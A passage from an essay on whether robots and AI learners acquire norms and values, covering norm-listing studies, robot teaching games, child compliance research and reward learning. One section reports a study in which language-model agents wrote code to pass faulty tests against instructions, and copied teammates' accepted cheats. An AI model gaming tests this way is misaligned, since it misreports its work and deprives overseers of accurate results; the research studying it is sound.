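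People also thought of fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, about five per scene compared with more than six, and agreed on them less. On average, 37% of participants had written down a given top-ten prescription, and 27% a given top-ten prohibition. A replication with 120 people per type of norm found the same pattern after replacing "not allowed", whose negation might have slowed people down, with "forbidden". The researchers also asked people what came to mind when they saw the scenes. For the restaurant, only one of the top ten prescriptions matched a common association, so participants had not just been naming things that go with restaurants.

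In a second task, people saw a scene and judged 14 actions one by one. Half of the actions came from the list for that scene and half from the lists for other scenes. The first version had 100 participants. The figures below are from the 2021 report, which had 322 participants after exclusions.

| | Norms listed for this scene | Norms listed for other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions: share who said yes | 95% | 51% |
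| Prescriptions: time to say yes | 1.09 seconds | 1.33 seconds |
| Prohibitions: share who said yes | 83% | 68% |
| Prohibitions: time to say yes | 1.52 seconds | 1.37 seconds |

Malle and colleagues think that seeing a library brings "be quiet" to mind at once, whereas a prohibition comes to mind only when someone considers breaking it. Murder is forbidden on every beach, for example, but people there don't need a sign to tell them. This would explain why people were slower with prohibitions in general, but not why they were slowest with the prohibitions that belonged to the scene. The researchers suspect that the latter result is an accident, and the difference had disappeared in a replication still under way with new scenes.

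The lists probably overstate how closely norms are tied to places. People accepted half of the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes, even though nobody had thought to list them for the new scene. The eight scenes were also very different from each other, and all were public. People might think of more bans for a dangerous place.

The researchers conclude that robots need the prescriptions for each context first, because these tell a robot what to do and people will expect them. Any action without an entry for that context counts as irrelevant there. This keeps the list of norms short, but it relies on a tendency not to consider inappropriate actions, which people have and robots may lack. A human porter never considers taking a short cut through an operating theatre during surgery, so hardly anyone would list a ban on it, but a planning program evaluates any route on its map. A robot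 may therefore need more bans than a person does, and people are worse at listing bans than other kinds of norms.

### Why bans are hard to learn by watching

The obvious way to fill the gaps is to let the robot watch people. At an ice-cream stand on a hot day, it would see them standing in line and eating ice cream, but only standing in line is a norm. The 2019 paper proposes some clues that could help the robot tell the difference. People queue in much the same way but eat in all sorts of ways, which suggests that something is regulating the queue. Waiting also inconveniences the person who waits while benefiting everyone else, and people rarely accept that unless a norm requires it.

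A robot has much less to see when a norm forbids something. People at the stand also don't take each other's cones, but the robot can't observe this, or at least can't distinguish it from everything else they aren't doing. They may leave something alone because a norm forbids taking it or because they don't want it.

How much a robot can learn from people's restraint depends on how tempted they were. In an invented example, ten visitors to a ward pass an open box of bandages and ten pass a cake on the counter, and nobody touches either.

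| | Bandages | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor leaves it alone if taking it is forbidden | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a visitor leaves it alone if taking it is allowed | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| How strongly ten visitors' restraint favours a ban | (0.99 / 0.97)¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 to 1 | (0.95 / 0.50)¹⁰ ≈ 613 to 1 |

The robot would be nearly certain about the cake but would have learned almost nothing about the bandages. Even to reach its conclusion about the cake, it would need to know that people like cake. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing program could use evidence about what people had given up, because a program would have to infer people's goals and compare what they did with what they could have done.

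A scolding shows much more clearly that something is forbidden, but somebody has to break the rule first. That seldom happens in a well-behaved community, which is where one would want to train a robot. Praise can't replace scolding, because people are rarely praised for standing in line or for not cheating in a test. The robot could break rules itself and see whether anyone objects, but a hospital can't allow that. Malle and colleagues therefore favour a mixed approach, in which designers supply a first set of norms and the robot learns the rest from instruction, observation and people's reactions.

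### Learning a norm without being sure where you are

People also disagree about norms, and a robot may meet only a few people. To handle this, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, gave each norm two numbers instead of one probability. The lower number is the amount of evidence for the norm, and the upper number is 1 minus the amount of evidence against it. If the robot has no evidence, the numbers are 0 and 1. If it has a lot of evidence that is evenly split, both are close to 0.5. A single probability could be 0.5 in both cases, so it wouldn't show how much evidence the robot has.

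Each new observation moves both ends of the interval:

new number = p₁ × old number + p₂ × number suggested by the observation

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. In a simplified example, p₂ is 0.1 and the robot starts with an interval of 0 to 1 for "reading is permitted in the library". One person indicates that it is, and the interval becomes 0.1 to 1. The next indicates that it isn't, and the interval becomes 0.09 to 0.9. The interval gets 10% narrower each time, whatever the person indicates, so its width shows how much evidence the robot has, and its position shows whether that evidence favors permission.

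The researchers tried this with two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the door and counted what it learned there towards both rooms.

| Is talking permitted? | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| In the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |

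Agent 2's intervals were narrower because it had used some of the evidence twice, and neither interval contains the correct figure. Confusion about the context had made the agent more confident and less accurate. A hospital robot might have the same problem if it learned the norms of the corridor and the sickroom together, from people standing in the doorway.

The two agents' "observations" were answers from participants in the recognition study rather than watched behavior. Those participants had said outright which actions were permitted, so the test avoided the problem of inferring a ban from people's restraint. The interval, like the number Baxter attached to ownership, shows how sure the robot is. It doesn't measure how much people care about the norm.

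Knowing the context is hard partly because researchers mean different things by it. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, examined 58 robotics papers that made substantial use of the term "social context" and found that only four defined it. One defined it as the positions and speeds of nearby people or robots, and another as the angle at which two of them approached each other. Either might give a robot enough information to avoid a collision in a corridor, but not to tell a doctor from a visitor.

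### A game with a hospital robot

Malle and colleagues designed a game in which a robot can make mistakes safely because it exists only as text or, later, in virtual reality. The robot starts with norms drawn from studies in which people list norms, and from hospital manuals, nurses' training materials and interviews. Its teacher should belong to the community where the robot will work. The teacher might tell the robot that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants it to take Ms. Jones's medication to her room. The robot then proposes a plan, and the teacher says what is wrong with it.

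The teacher might have to correct the robot about which context it is in. For example, the robot may act as if it were already in the patient's room when it is still in the hallway. The teacher then names the right context and perhaps points out how to recognise it.

Or the robot may be missing a norm. It plans to pick up pain medication and leave, and the teacher tells it that this drug requires the chief physician's permission. The robot adds the norm to its list for that context.

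A robot may also know all the relevant norms but misjudge how strongly each one applies. For example, it sees an open door and goes in when it should have announced itself first. The teacher tells the robot that announcing itself matters more, and the robot adjusts the numbers that represent the strength of each norm. It keeps both actions on its list because going in was not wrong in itself.

Pressing a scolding button could mean any of these things. A robot that misread it might conclude that it should not enter rooms, when the person only wanted it to knock first. The game gives each kind of mistake its own kind of correction, so the robot doesn't have to guess.

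Some corrections require the robot to split a context into narrower ones. The robot may begin with the norm that it should be quiet in a patient's room, then learn to answer if the patient asks a question and to announce itself if it is bringing medication. These norms conflict only if the robot treats "in a patient's room" as a single context, so it has to store the narrower contexts separately. Its list of contexts will keep growing, and it will have to recognise each one.

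Because the robot can compare many teachers, it could also point out where they contradict each other and ask them to explain, which might help the hospital too. But somebody would have to decide what happens when the teachers keep disagreeing, and the definition requires only that "a sufficient number" demand and follow a norm.

### What researchers have tested since

In 2020, Malle and colleagues wrote that their model had not yet been fully tested. Since then, they and others at Brown have tested parts of it, including whether people teach in the way the game expects. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reports that in initial studies by Vivienne Chi and Malle, most people who taught a robot to behave properly in a medical setting both told it what to do and judged what it did.

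In a later experiment, *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated healthcare robot and could choose each time whether to instruct it or evaluate the action it proposed. 89.5% of them used both methods, switching between them depending on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how well it seemed to be learning. A program that accepts only rewards, or only instructions, therefore ignores part of what most teachers offer.

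Hsiung and colleagues built a program that accepts both instructions and grades. An instruction makes the named action more likely in that situation. A grade makes the action the robot has just taken more or less likely, in proportion to the grade. The robot had to cross a grid of 50 squares to a goal without entering prohibited rooms, and it could tell the rooms apart only by their colour. The researchers programmed several artificial teachers with different styles and used no human ones.

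One of the artificial teachers graded each step by how much better it was than the robot's usual behaviour, taking distant consequences into account, much as COACH assumes people do. This worked badly. Robots that gave weight to future reward reached the goal but broke many rules, and those that focused on immediate reward kept the rules but rarely reached the goal. The robot treated each grade as an assessment of its last step, while the teacher was assessing where its behaviour would lead. A teacher that compared each step with ideal behaviour, and took off extra for entering a prohibited room, did much better. So did teachers that combined such grades with instructions. A mix of about 70% instruction and 30% grading seemed the best compromise, though the exact proportions made little difference.

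The robot learned five numbers, one reward for each colour. Malle and colleagues had criticised this format two years earlier, and Malle and Eric Rosen worked on both papers. Another paper from the same research, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, explicitly treats a set of norms for a context as a reward function. The format does no harm in the grid, because there is one teacher and every prohibited room is simply prohibited. A low number for red could equally mean that the hospital bans robots from red rooms or that one nurse prefers to be alone in there. The difference would matter only if someone else took over the teaching, which the experiment didn't include.

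Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, studied how teaching a robot affects people's trust in it. Participants either taught a virtual healthcare robot interactively or only supervised it. Over 15 trials, the experimenters had the robot progress from frequent mistakes to nearly flawless behaviour. The teachers lost less trust than the supervisors when the robot made its early mistakes, trusted it more with additional tasks, and took more of the credit for its improvement, even when that improvement was slow.

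They were taking credit for something the experimenters had arranged. A hospital might welcome the extra trust, but it came from the experience of teaching, so people would presumably also trust a robot that had learned the wrong norm, as long as it seemed to be improving. Hsiung and colleagues used artificial teachers, and Chi and Malle's learner was artificial. A full test would have real people teach a robot that really learns, and then put the robot in contexts nobody had taught it about.

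### Models that arrive with norms

Malle and Scheutz were thinking of programmers when they said that nobody could write down all the norms in advance. But in a sense, people had already written down many of them in advice columns, novels, manuals and complaints, and large language models train on such text. A robot that runs on one of these models starts with some idea of how to behave in a library or a sickroom, without anyone having to list the norms for those places. Models also trained on images can identify many of the contexts that seemed too hard for a robot to recognize in 2019.

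Such a model still has to find out which community's norms apply, since it learned from text by many communities. This may not be difficult if someone tells it. In the household tests described earlier, models nearly always followed a house rule, even after the researchers reversed it. They did much worse when they had to work out a rule from people's reactions. They may also have trouble with norms that people follow but never put into words, such as who goes first when two people reach a narrow gap together.

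*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied norms of this kind with a game that lasted about six seconds. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and both had to cross the same spot. Each started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. Whoever crossed first got another 50. If they collided, both lost all their points, and the driver lost a further 100 and the pedestrian a further 150. The players couldn't talk and didn't know who their partner was. 96 adults played 3,456 games with each other.

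The researchers then had five small, fast language models, including Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-Mini, take over from one player at 6,924 moments in the recorded games. Each model controlled its player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued, and a separate program estimated what would have happened. Given only a neutral description of the game, three models raised the risk of a collision without getting across first more often. A fourth got across first more often but also raised the risk. The fifth, GPT-5.4-Mini, was safer than people but yielded too much. Asking the models to work out the other player's intentions first didn't help in general, and asking them to avoid risk made them too cautious.

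Yang and colleagues compared the human games that had gone well with those that had gone badly and found three differences. In good games, it became clear early on who would cross first. The researchers measured this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

uncertainty = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the estimated probability of each of the three outcomes (pedestrian first, car first or a collision). The uncertainty is about 1.58 if all three are equally likely, and about 0.57 if one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each.

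The players in good games also took complementary roles, with one pressing ahead while the other held back. The researchers call this "value alignment", but they calculated it from each player's distance and speed, so it describes who was in a hurry rather than what either player valued. Finally, the player who was closer or faster at the start usually went first, and both seemed to recognise this.

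When the researchers explained these three principles in the prompt, three of the models had a lower risk of collision than people and got across first about as often. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small programs to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had people play against these programs. The two players' combined score was nearly four times as high with the principles as with the neutral description. It was also 43% higher than when two people played each other, and the human partners did well too.

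Part of this success came simply from telling the model to avoid collisions. The program that copied the risk-averse prompt had a combined score only about 11% lower, so by that measure the prompt accounted for about 85% of the improvement over the neutral description. The principles still helped, particularly when a program played against a copy of itself. Two identical players that both yield can get stuck, and a rule about who has the advantage lets one of them go.

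Yang and colleagues also trained programs to imitate the human games directly, and none did as well as the program given the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on mediocre or failed ones, apparently because its games included no recoveries from a bad start. The researchers conclude that a norm has to be explicit and that a program can't learn it by imitation. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because the imitators were small programs that learned from these games alone, while the other program had copied a language model that was given the principles. The principles also worked without being stated explicitly to the program, when the researchers turned them into rewards for one that learned by trial and error. Rewards could evidently teach a norm once somebody had worked out what it was, as the researchers had done here.

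It is also uncertain whether these principles are norms in Malle's sense. The players followed them, at least in the games that went well, but nothing in the experiment showed that they demanded this of each other. The scoring alone gave them good reason to coordinate. Even when neither side had a head start, the car tended to go first, probably because the pedestrian was penalized more for a collision. On many real streets people demand that cars let pedestrians go first, and a car that had learned from this game might drive as if pedestrians would get out of its way.

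## Did any of these robots acquire values?

Parents ask a similar question about their children. A three-year-old who leaves a forbidden toy alone may have accepted the rule as her own, or she may be waiting for her mother to leave the room. Psychologists have ways to distinguish internalisation from mere obedience, and researchers could try several of them on robots.

### Children left alone with forbidden toys

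Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa, who visited a laboratory with their mothers at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. One room had a shelf of attractive toys within easy reach, and the mother told the child not to touch them. In another room, she asked the child to put away toys scattered over the floor.

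The researchers distinguished two kinds of obedience. In committed compliance, the child takes on the mother's aim as its own. It might look at the shelf, say "no-no toys" and turn away without prompting. In situational compliance, the child cooperates only while the mother keeps up the pressure. It stops touching the toys when she objects, but soon returns to the shelf. Coders classified the child's behavior in each 30-second stretch of tidying or of paying attention to the shelf. The stretches that fit neither kind included various forms of disobedience.

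| | 14 months | 45 months |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf: committed compliance | 40% | 85% |
| Shelf: situational compliance | 9% | 4% |
| Tidying: committed compliance | 14% | 29% |
| Tidying: situational compliance | 14% | 32% |

Deechee's "self-prohibitions" sounded a lot like "no-no toys", so remarks of this kind are not enough to show that values were acquired. Kochanska and her co-authors also observed the children when they were alone. The mother repeated the ban, gave the child some dull sorting to do and went into the next room. After a minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the forbidden toys for a minute and left. The child then had another six minutes alone. The researchers scored how long the child resisted the toys and how much the child played with them.

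Children who had shown more committed compliance at the shelf were better at leaving the toys alone when nobody was there, while those who had shown more situational compliance did worse. Both results held after the researchers accounted for how forcefully the mother controlled her child.

The correlations were modest. The highest between committed compliance at the shelf and restraint when alone was 0.38, or about 14% of the variation between children. Compliance in one kind of task also rarely predicted behavior in the other. A child who willingly left the shelf alone was not especially likely to keep tidying after its mother had gone. If a value guides many different actions, these children had not yet acquired one that covered everything their mothers wanted.

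Fear might also explain some of the restraint. Timid children showed more committed compliance at the shelf, and the analysis that controlled for the mother's forcefulness didn't control for timidity. A nervous child in a strange room might leave the toys alone whatever its mother had said. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a review of many studies, notes that it can be hard to judge why a child complies.

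Psychologists therefore look for several signs at once. In *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, mothers rated how their children behaved when no adult was present, whether they owned up to misdeeds and tried to make amends, and whether they got upset when a guest broke a household rule. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* describes a test of temptation for children aged four and a half. An experimenter offered a prize for guessing which stuffed animals were hidden under some scarves. The child could touch them only with the tip of one finger and must not peek. Then the experimenter left for three minutes. The game was impossible to win within the rules, so the child could get the prize only by cheating. (The experimenter afterwards apologised for bringing the wrong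 animals and let every child win.)

### Children who object when someone else breaks a rule

Children also enforce rules on others. In two studies reported in *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), an experimenter showed two- and three-year-olds a simple game. After the children had played for a while, a puppet asked to join in and made a mistake. In the control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake, so a child who merely disliked the movement would object in both conditions. Children of both ages protested at the mistake. Three-year-olds in particular appealed to the rule, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!"

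Researchers in this field pay attention to how a protest is worded. *How to Dax?*, a study of preschool children, counts "No, not in that way" as imperative protest, because the child might only want the other player to stop. It counts "That is incorrect. You have to do it like that" as normative protest.

In later experiments, three-year-olds protested at the "wrong" use of an object after seeing an adult use it once, and five-year-olds protested even when the breach would help them win a competitive game, according to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*. *The emergence of human prosociality* reports that three-year-olds also object when someone destroys or throws away another person's property. Baxter could obey rules like these but could not enforce them when others broke them.

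Many children keep quiet when they see someone do something wrong, though. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, 46 children aged three to six watched an adult do something wrong. Sixteen protested openly, and only five of those said outright that the act was wrong. Of the 30 who were silent, 17 looked uneasy or angry. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a child doesn't hold a norm, and it would be equally weak evidence about a robot that was able to protest.

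### Taking away the worth of a reward

A learner that keeps to a rule when nobody reacts may just have formed a habit. Researchers who study animals use outcome devaluation to separate habits from actions that aim at a result. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive by pairing it with an injection that makes the rat ill. *Place vs. Response Learning* explains that if the rat then stops pressing, it was pressing for the food, and if it continues, researchers class the pressing as a habit.

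*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version. Mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. They could fill up on that flavour for 45 minutes before one test, and on a different flavour before another. The mice were full both times, so any difference had to come from the flavour. The lever delivered nothing during the tests, so the mice could not learn from each unwanted sip. Mice with little training pressed less when they had filled up on the flavour the lever used to deliver.

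More training usually makes behaviour less sensitive to changes in a reward's value, but not always. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats pressed less for a devalued reward after 16 training sessions, but not after two, eight or 31. Two or eight sessions would normally be considered too few to form a habit.

The same test would give different results with different kinds of robot. Suppose a robot leaves the late father's mug on the table because its owner praises it each evening for doing so. It has learned a value of 1 for leaving the mug. Taking the mug is worth 0.1, because it makes clearing the table slightly quicker. Then someone edits the program so that praise is worth nothing. A robot that plans ahead would recalculate and take the mug that evening. A robot that uses Q-learning would still have the stored values of 1 and 0.1, so it would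 leave the mug. If it kept learning at a rate of 0.5, the value of leaving the mug would halve each evening, reaching 0.0625 after the fourth. The robot would look as if it cared about the mug for those four evenings, then take it on the fifth.

One could also detect the habit by devaluing what the rule protects. For example, the robot might learn that the mug never belonged to the owner's father and that she no longer minds what happens to it, although she still absent-mindedly praises the robot for leaving it alone.

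| What the robot has | Praise loses its worth | The mug loses its worth |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for getting praise | Takes the mug | Leaves it |
| A habit | Leaves it, at least for a while | Leaves it |
| Concern for the owner's keepsakes | Leaves it | Takes the mug |

Only the robot that cares about keepsakes ignores the first change and responds to the second. The published experiments with these robots include neither change.

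### The robots compared

The table below applies the five questions to the main robots and simulated learners. "Left out" means the program lacked what the question is about, such as any pursuit of approval. "By design" means the program guaranteed the result, so a test would have shown little. "Failed" applies only to learners that had a real chance to do the right thing and didn't.

| Learner | Learned what to prefer | Lasts without reactions | Handles new cases for the right reason | Resists shortcuts to approval | Weighs the rule against other aims |
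|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deechee | Left out | By design | Partly | Left out | Left out |
| French robot arm and Leonardo | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Left out | Left out |
| Sophie | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| TurtleBot with TAMER | Partly | Failed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| TurtleBot with COACH | Partly | By design | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
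| Reward-maximising dogs | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Failed | Not tested |
| Action-signalling dogs | Partly | By design | Not tested | Passed | Not tested |
| Baxter | Partly | By design | Partly | Left out | Left out |
| Arm that learned from pushes | Partly | By design | Partly | Left out | Partly |
| Altruism program | Partly | By design | Partly | Left out | Partly |
| Hospital robot on a grid | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly |

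The fifth question also covers whether the learner expects others to follow the rule. The table has no column for this because none of the programs could detect when someone else broke a rule.

Twenty of the 55 entries are "not tested", and only two are "failed". The experiments therefore provide little evidence that robots can't acquire values. Mostly, their designers were working on something else, such as vocabulary or faster training, and had no reason to check whether the robots had acquired values.

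The successes in the column on lasting behaviour are the most misleading. Six learners would have kept their behaviour indefinitely, but only because their programs ignored a lack of feedback or treated it as a sign that nothing was wrong. The closest thing to a fair test was unplanned. While the TurtleBot trained with TAMER was still learning, it stopped staying still after approval dropped.

Almost every entry in the first column is "partly", because people supplied the particulars (which object, which route, how high to carry a cup) while the designers decided what counted as good or bad. A child would probably be marked "partly" too, since nobody chooses to find sweets pleasant or scolding unpleasant. Apart from Deechee's entry, then, this column doesn't separate robots from people.

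The single "passed" in the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because the action-signalling dogs had no use for praise except as information. The four-year-old alone with the scarves, by contrast, wants the prize and has to give it up to keep to the rules. Resisting temptation shows commitment only if the learner is tempted, and no robot in the table gave up something it wanted and could have had in order to follow a rule.

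The arm and the altruism program come closest to having values. Both could trade one aim off against another, and both applied what they had learned in situations where nobody had corrected them. But the arm would abandon an aim after a few pushes the other way, and when the altruism program moved to a game about money, the researchers had to tell it what in that game corresponded to an onion. On this evidence, none of the learners acquired a value in the full sense. Whether they had begun to acquire one depends on what a value requires, which is disputed.

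### Whether children's values start the same way

One view is that these robots differ from young children only in degree. Children begin by doing what pleases their parents, and nobody can say exactly when a toddler's wish to please becomes a conviction. *From compliance to self-regulation* used data on 1,364 children and describes a progression from situational to committed compliance. The relationship with the parent seems to help. Kochanska, Aksan and Koenig (1995), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, found that toddlers who shared more happy moments with their mothers later did better on some measures of internalisation.

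Even a child's protest at other people's mistakes might come from approval. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that a child who has watched an adult play a game comes to expect a warm feeling when the game goes that way. When a puppet plays differently, the feeling doesn't come, and the child tries to put things right. By 18 to 36 months, some children have also learned by trial and error that "no", "stop" and "must" are "pushy words" that change what others do. If this is correct, a reinforcement learner with a richer social life might do everything that has impressed psychologists in three-year-olds, and it would be unfair to demand more of robots than of children.

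The Iowa study makes this harder to accept. Situational compliance, in which children obeyed half-heartedly, never went with more internalisation, and at the shelf it went with less. If internalisation were just more of the same obedience, these children should have shown at least a little restraint when alone. Situational compliance could still come first in a child's development, even if it is a poor predictor of which children will internalise most. But then something has to change as the child develops, and more approval may not be enough to change it, since the reward-maximising dogs only got better at collecting praise.

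Internalising a rule may also change a child's idea of itself. Kochanska, Koenig and colleagues report in *Children's conscience during toddler and preschool years* that children who had internalised their parents' rules more strongly were later more competent and better socialised. For the mother's rules, this link was mediated by the child's "moral self", roughly its view of itself as someone who behaves well. None of the robots had a view of itself that a rule could become part of. Nothing obviously prevents engineers from building one that does, so this argument applies only to the existing robots.

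### Whether a rewarded learner has to want the reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes a common objection to these experiments, that a robot trained with praise can only ever want praise. He argues that common training methods need not produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A reward optimizer that gets its reward for eating pizza, for instance, would skip the pizza if it could have the reward anyway. But reward strengthens whatever in the learner led to the rewarded action, and that may have been an inclination to eat pizza, without any thought of reward.

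COACH fits this description well. It reinforced the TurtleBot's movements without teaching the robot to expect or value praise. After training, the robot was disposed to follow a pink ball, but it had no goal of getting the trainer to press the praise button. Similarly, a parent's encouragement may have led a person to like a childhood dish for itself rather than for the encouragement.

The argument has limits, some of which Turner states himself. It concerns what he calls the model-free policy gradient setting, in which training adjusts a policy directly and the learner has no model of what its actions lead to. It doesn't cover Sophie and the reward-maximising dogs, whose method was to pursue reward. Critics add that even model-free policy gradient training can produce a learner that plans, and that this planner may well aim at reward. A small wheeled robot that chooses between five movements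 is unlikely to develop such a planner, but a large model might.

A robot that doesn't want reward may not want anything else either. The TurtleBot's disposition to follow the ball would survive if praise lost its worth, but a rat's habit of pressing a lever also survives when its reward loses its worth. de Font Reaulx describes a related difficulty with using reinforcement learning to model natural agents, which is that reward is supposed to be both a simple signal that updates the learner and what the agent basically values and tries to achieve. The signal that trained the TurtleBot clearly updated it. If Turner is right, the robot didn't value that signal, so something else would have to fill the second role, and in the TurtleBot nothing did. Turner's argument shows that praise could in principle train a robot to care about a mug, but we would still have to check whether it had done so.

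### Whether a norm requires a grasp of what others demand

Some researchers would say that the robots lacked something more basic than motivation. According to Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013), children as young as two or three understand the rules of simple games as "agent-neutral", meaning that they apply to anyone who plays. A learner that has only found out which of its own actions get it into trouble doesn't know that there is a rule. *Young children enforce social norms* argues that preschool children probably correct others because they identify with their group and want to preserve its ways, and that self-interest does not easily explain this behavior.

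Malle and his colleagues set a similar standard for robots, and Baxter did not meet it. The altruism program learned from a group of people, but it learned only what they did, not what they would have thought of a player who never shared.

The evidence from children is open to dispute, however. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* points out that in the experiments, one adult did something once, in one context, and nobody expressed approval. The children had no evidence that the adult was following a rule, so if they were announcing one, they had a very loose idea of what counts as a rule. The paper proposes making the puppet's right and wrong moves equally familiar to the child. If the protests then disappeared, surprise would explain them better than a grasp of rules. A robot that said "that's wrong" whenever it saw an unfamiliar movement would be easy to build and would pass the original test.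 *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) also examines how much this method can reveal about what children understand.

Current AI agents allow a different test, because they can read a rule and also see how others treat it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language models programming problems in which one of the tests of the code was faulty. Every agent was instructed not to write code just to get past a test, and to report the problem if the task couldn't be done. Agents in teams could also see what their teammates had submitted and, in most conditions, whether it had been accepted. The figures below come from three of the 17 experiments, all with gpt-5.6-luna.

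| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat judged by a reviewer that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rule stayed the same throughout, but the agents' evidence about whether anyone enforced it changed. Vaid thinks the agents treated the "accepted" label as permission. In one comparison, 4 of 68 agents cheated when the shared record was empty, but 30 of 68 working alone cheated after reading one sentence that said code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, even though they had seen no cheat to copy. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied a cheat from 96% to 68%.

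Most of them still cheated, so permission can't be the whole explanation. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, and a rejected cheat contains the same instructions as an accepted one.

These agents had more of what the third view requires than any robot in the table. They had the rule in writing and could tell what their group accepted. Many then followed the group, so knowing what others accept can lead an agent to abandon a norm, even though that knowledge may be necessary for holding one. This resembles situational compliance in children, because the agents' conduct depended on what their surroundings seemed to allow. On a new problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the shared record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The effect was much weaker when a fresh agent took over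 with only the first one's notes, with figures of 39% and 32%.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, with a teammate's accepted cheat in view. None of the robots in the table faced a comparable test. An agent that valued honest work would behave this way, but thorough training in reporting faulty tests could produce the same behaviour without any wider concern for honesty. Vaid tested no other model from Anthropic, Opus 5.5's developer, but cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. To find out whether Opus 5.5 had a value or a well-trained response to one kind of problem, researchers would have to tempt it to cheat in settings that look nothing like a faulty test.

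### Whether anything can matter to a machine with nothing to lose

Enactivists reject the assumption made so far, that the right behaviour or the right internal organisation would be enough for a robot to have values. Förster (2019), in *Enactivism and Robotic Language Acquisition*, assessed his own work with Deechee by their standards. On their account, a situation has value for a system to the extent that it helps or threatens the processes by which the system maintains itself. These processes must also be precarious, meaning that they would stop if the system did nothing. Food matters to a bacterium because the bacterium would die without it, but a box with a heart on it made no such difference to Deechee.

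Deechee failed this standard because it couldn't repair itself, did nothing to stop people from switching it off, and had likes that came from a random list. Förster accepts the criticism without much regret, because he meant the list of likes only as a placeholder. He can't name any physical machine that would meet the standard, and suggests that some computer viruses might be the only artificial systems that do.

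The same reasoning applies to every learner in the table. The French robot lost nothing if it avoided a harmless cup, and the arm was no worse off when coffee spilled on the laptop. It made no difference to the robots whether the numbers in their programs were high or low. Schwartz's view that values are inseparable from feeling supports a similar conclusion for a different reason. This is the most thorough of the four positions, because answering it would require a different kind of robot rather than better teaching.

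But the standard seems to pick out the wrong cases. A computer virus that copies itself to avoid deletion has something to lose, yet hardly anyone would say it has values. And much of what people value has little to do with staying alive. The owner would survive losing her father's mug. Enactivists can reply that people also maintain social identities, such as being somebody's daughter, and that losing the mug would threaten hers. This is plausible, but it weakens the case against robots, because a social identity doesn't obviously require a metabolism. Förster considers whether a robot could count as autonomous as a conversation partner, even if it doesn't count as autonomous as a machine that has to stay intact. He concludes that Deechee still wouldn't qualify, because it did nothing to keep a conversation going.

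He also disagrees with the enactivists about where values have to come from. He thinks something has to start an interaction before any learning can come from it, and arbitrary likes and dislikes would do. Values that arise from the interaction could replace them later. A baby's early preferences may seem nearly as arbitrary from its own point of view, since it didn't choose them either. On this account, Deechee could reasonably start with the random list, but the problem was that its program could never replace it.

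Förster suggests rewarding a future robot for conversational moves that keep the exchange going, which would give it something to lose, at least in its role as a partner. This would be an odd first value. A teacher who ended the conversation would take away the one thing the robot had reason to protect, so the robot might learn to prolong the lesson instead of learning its content.
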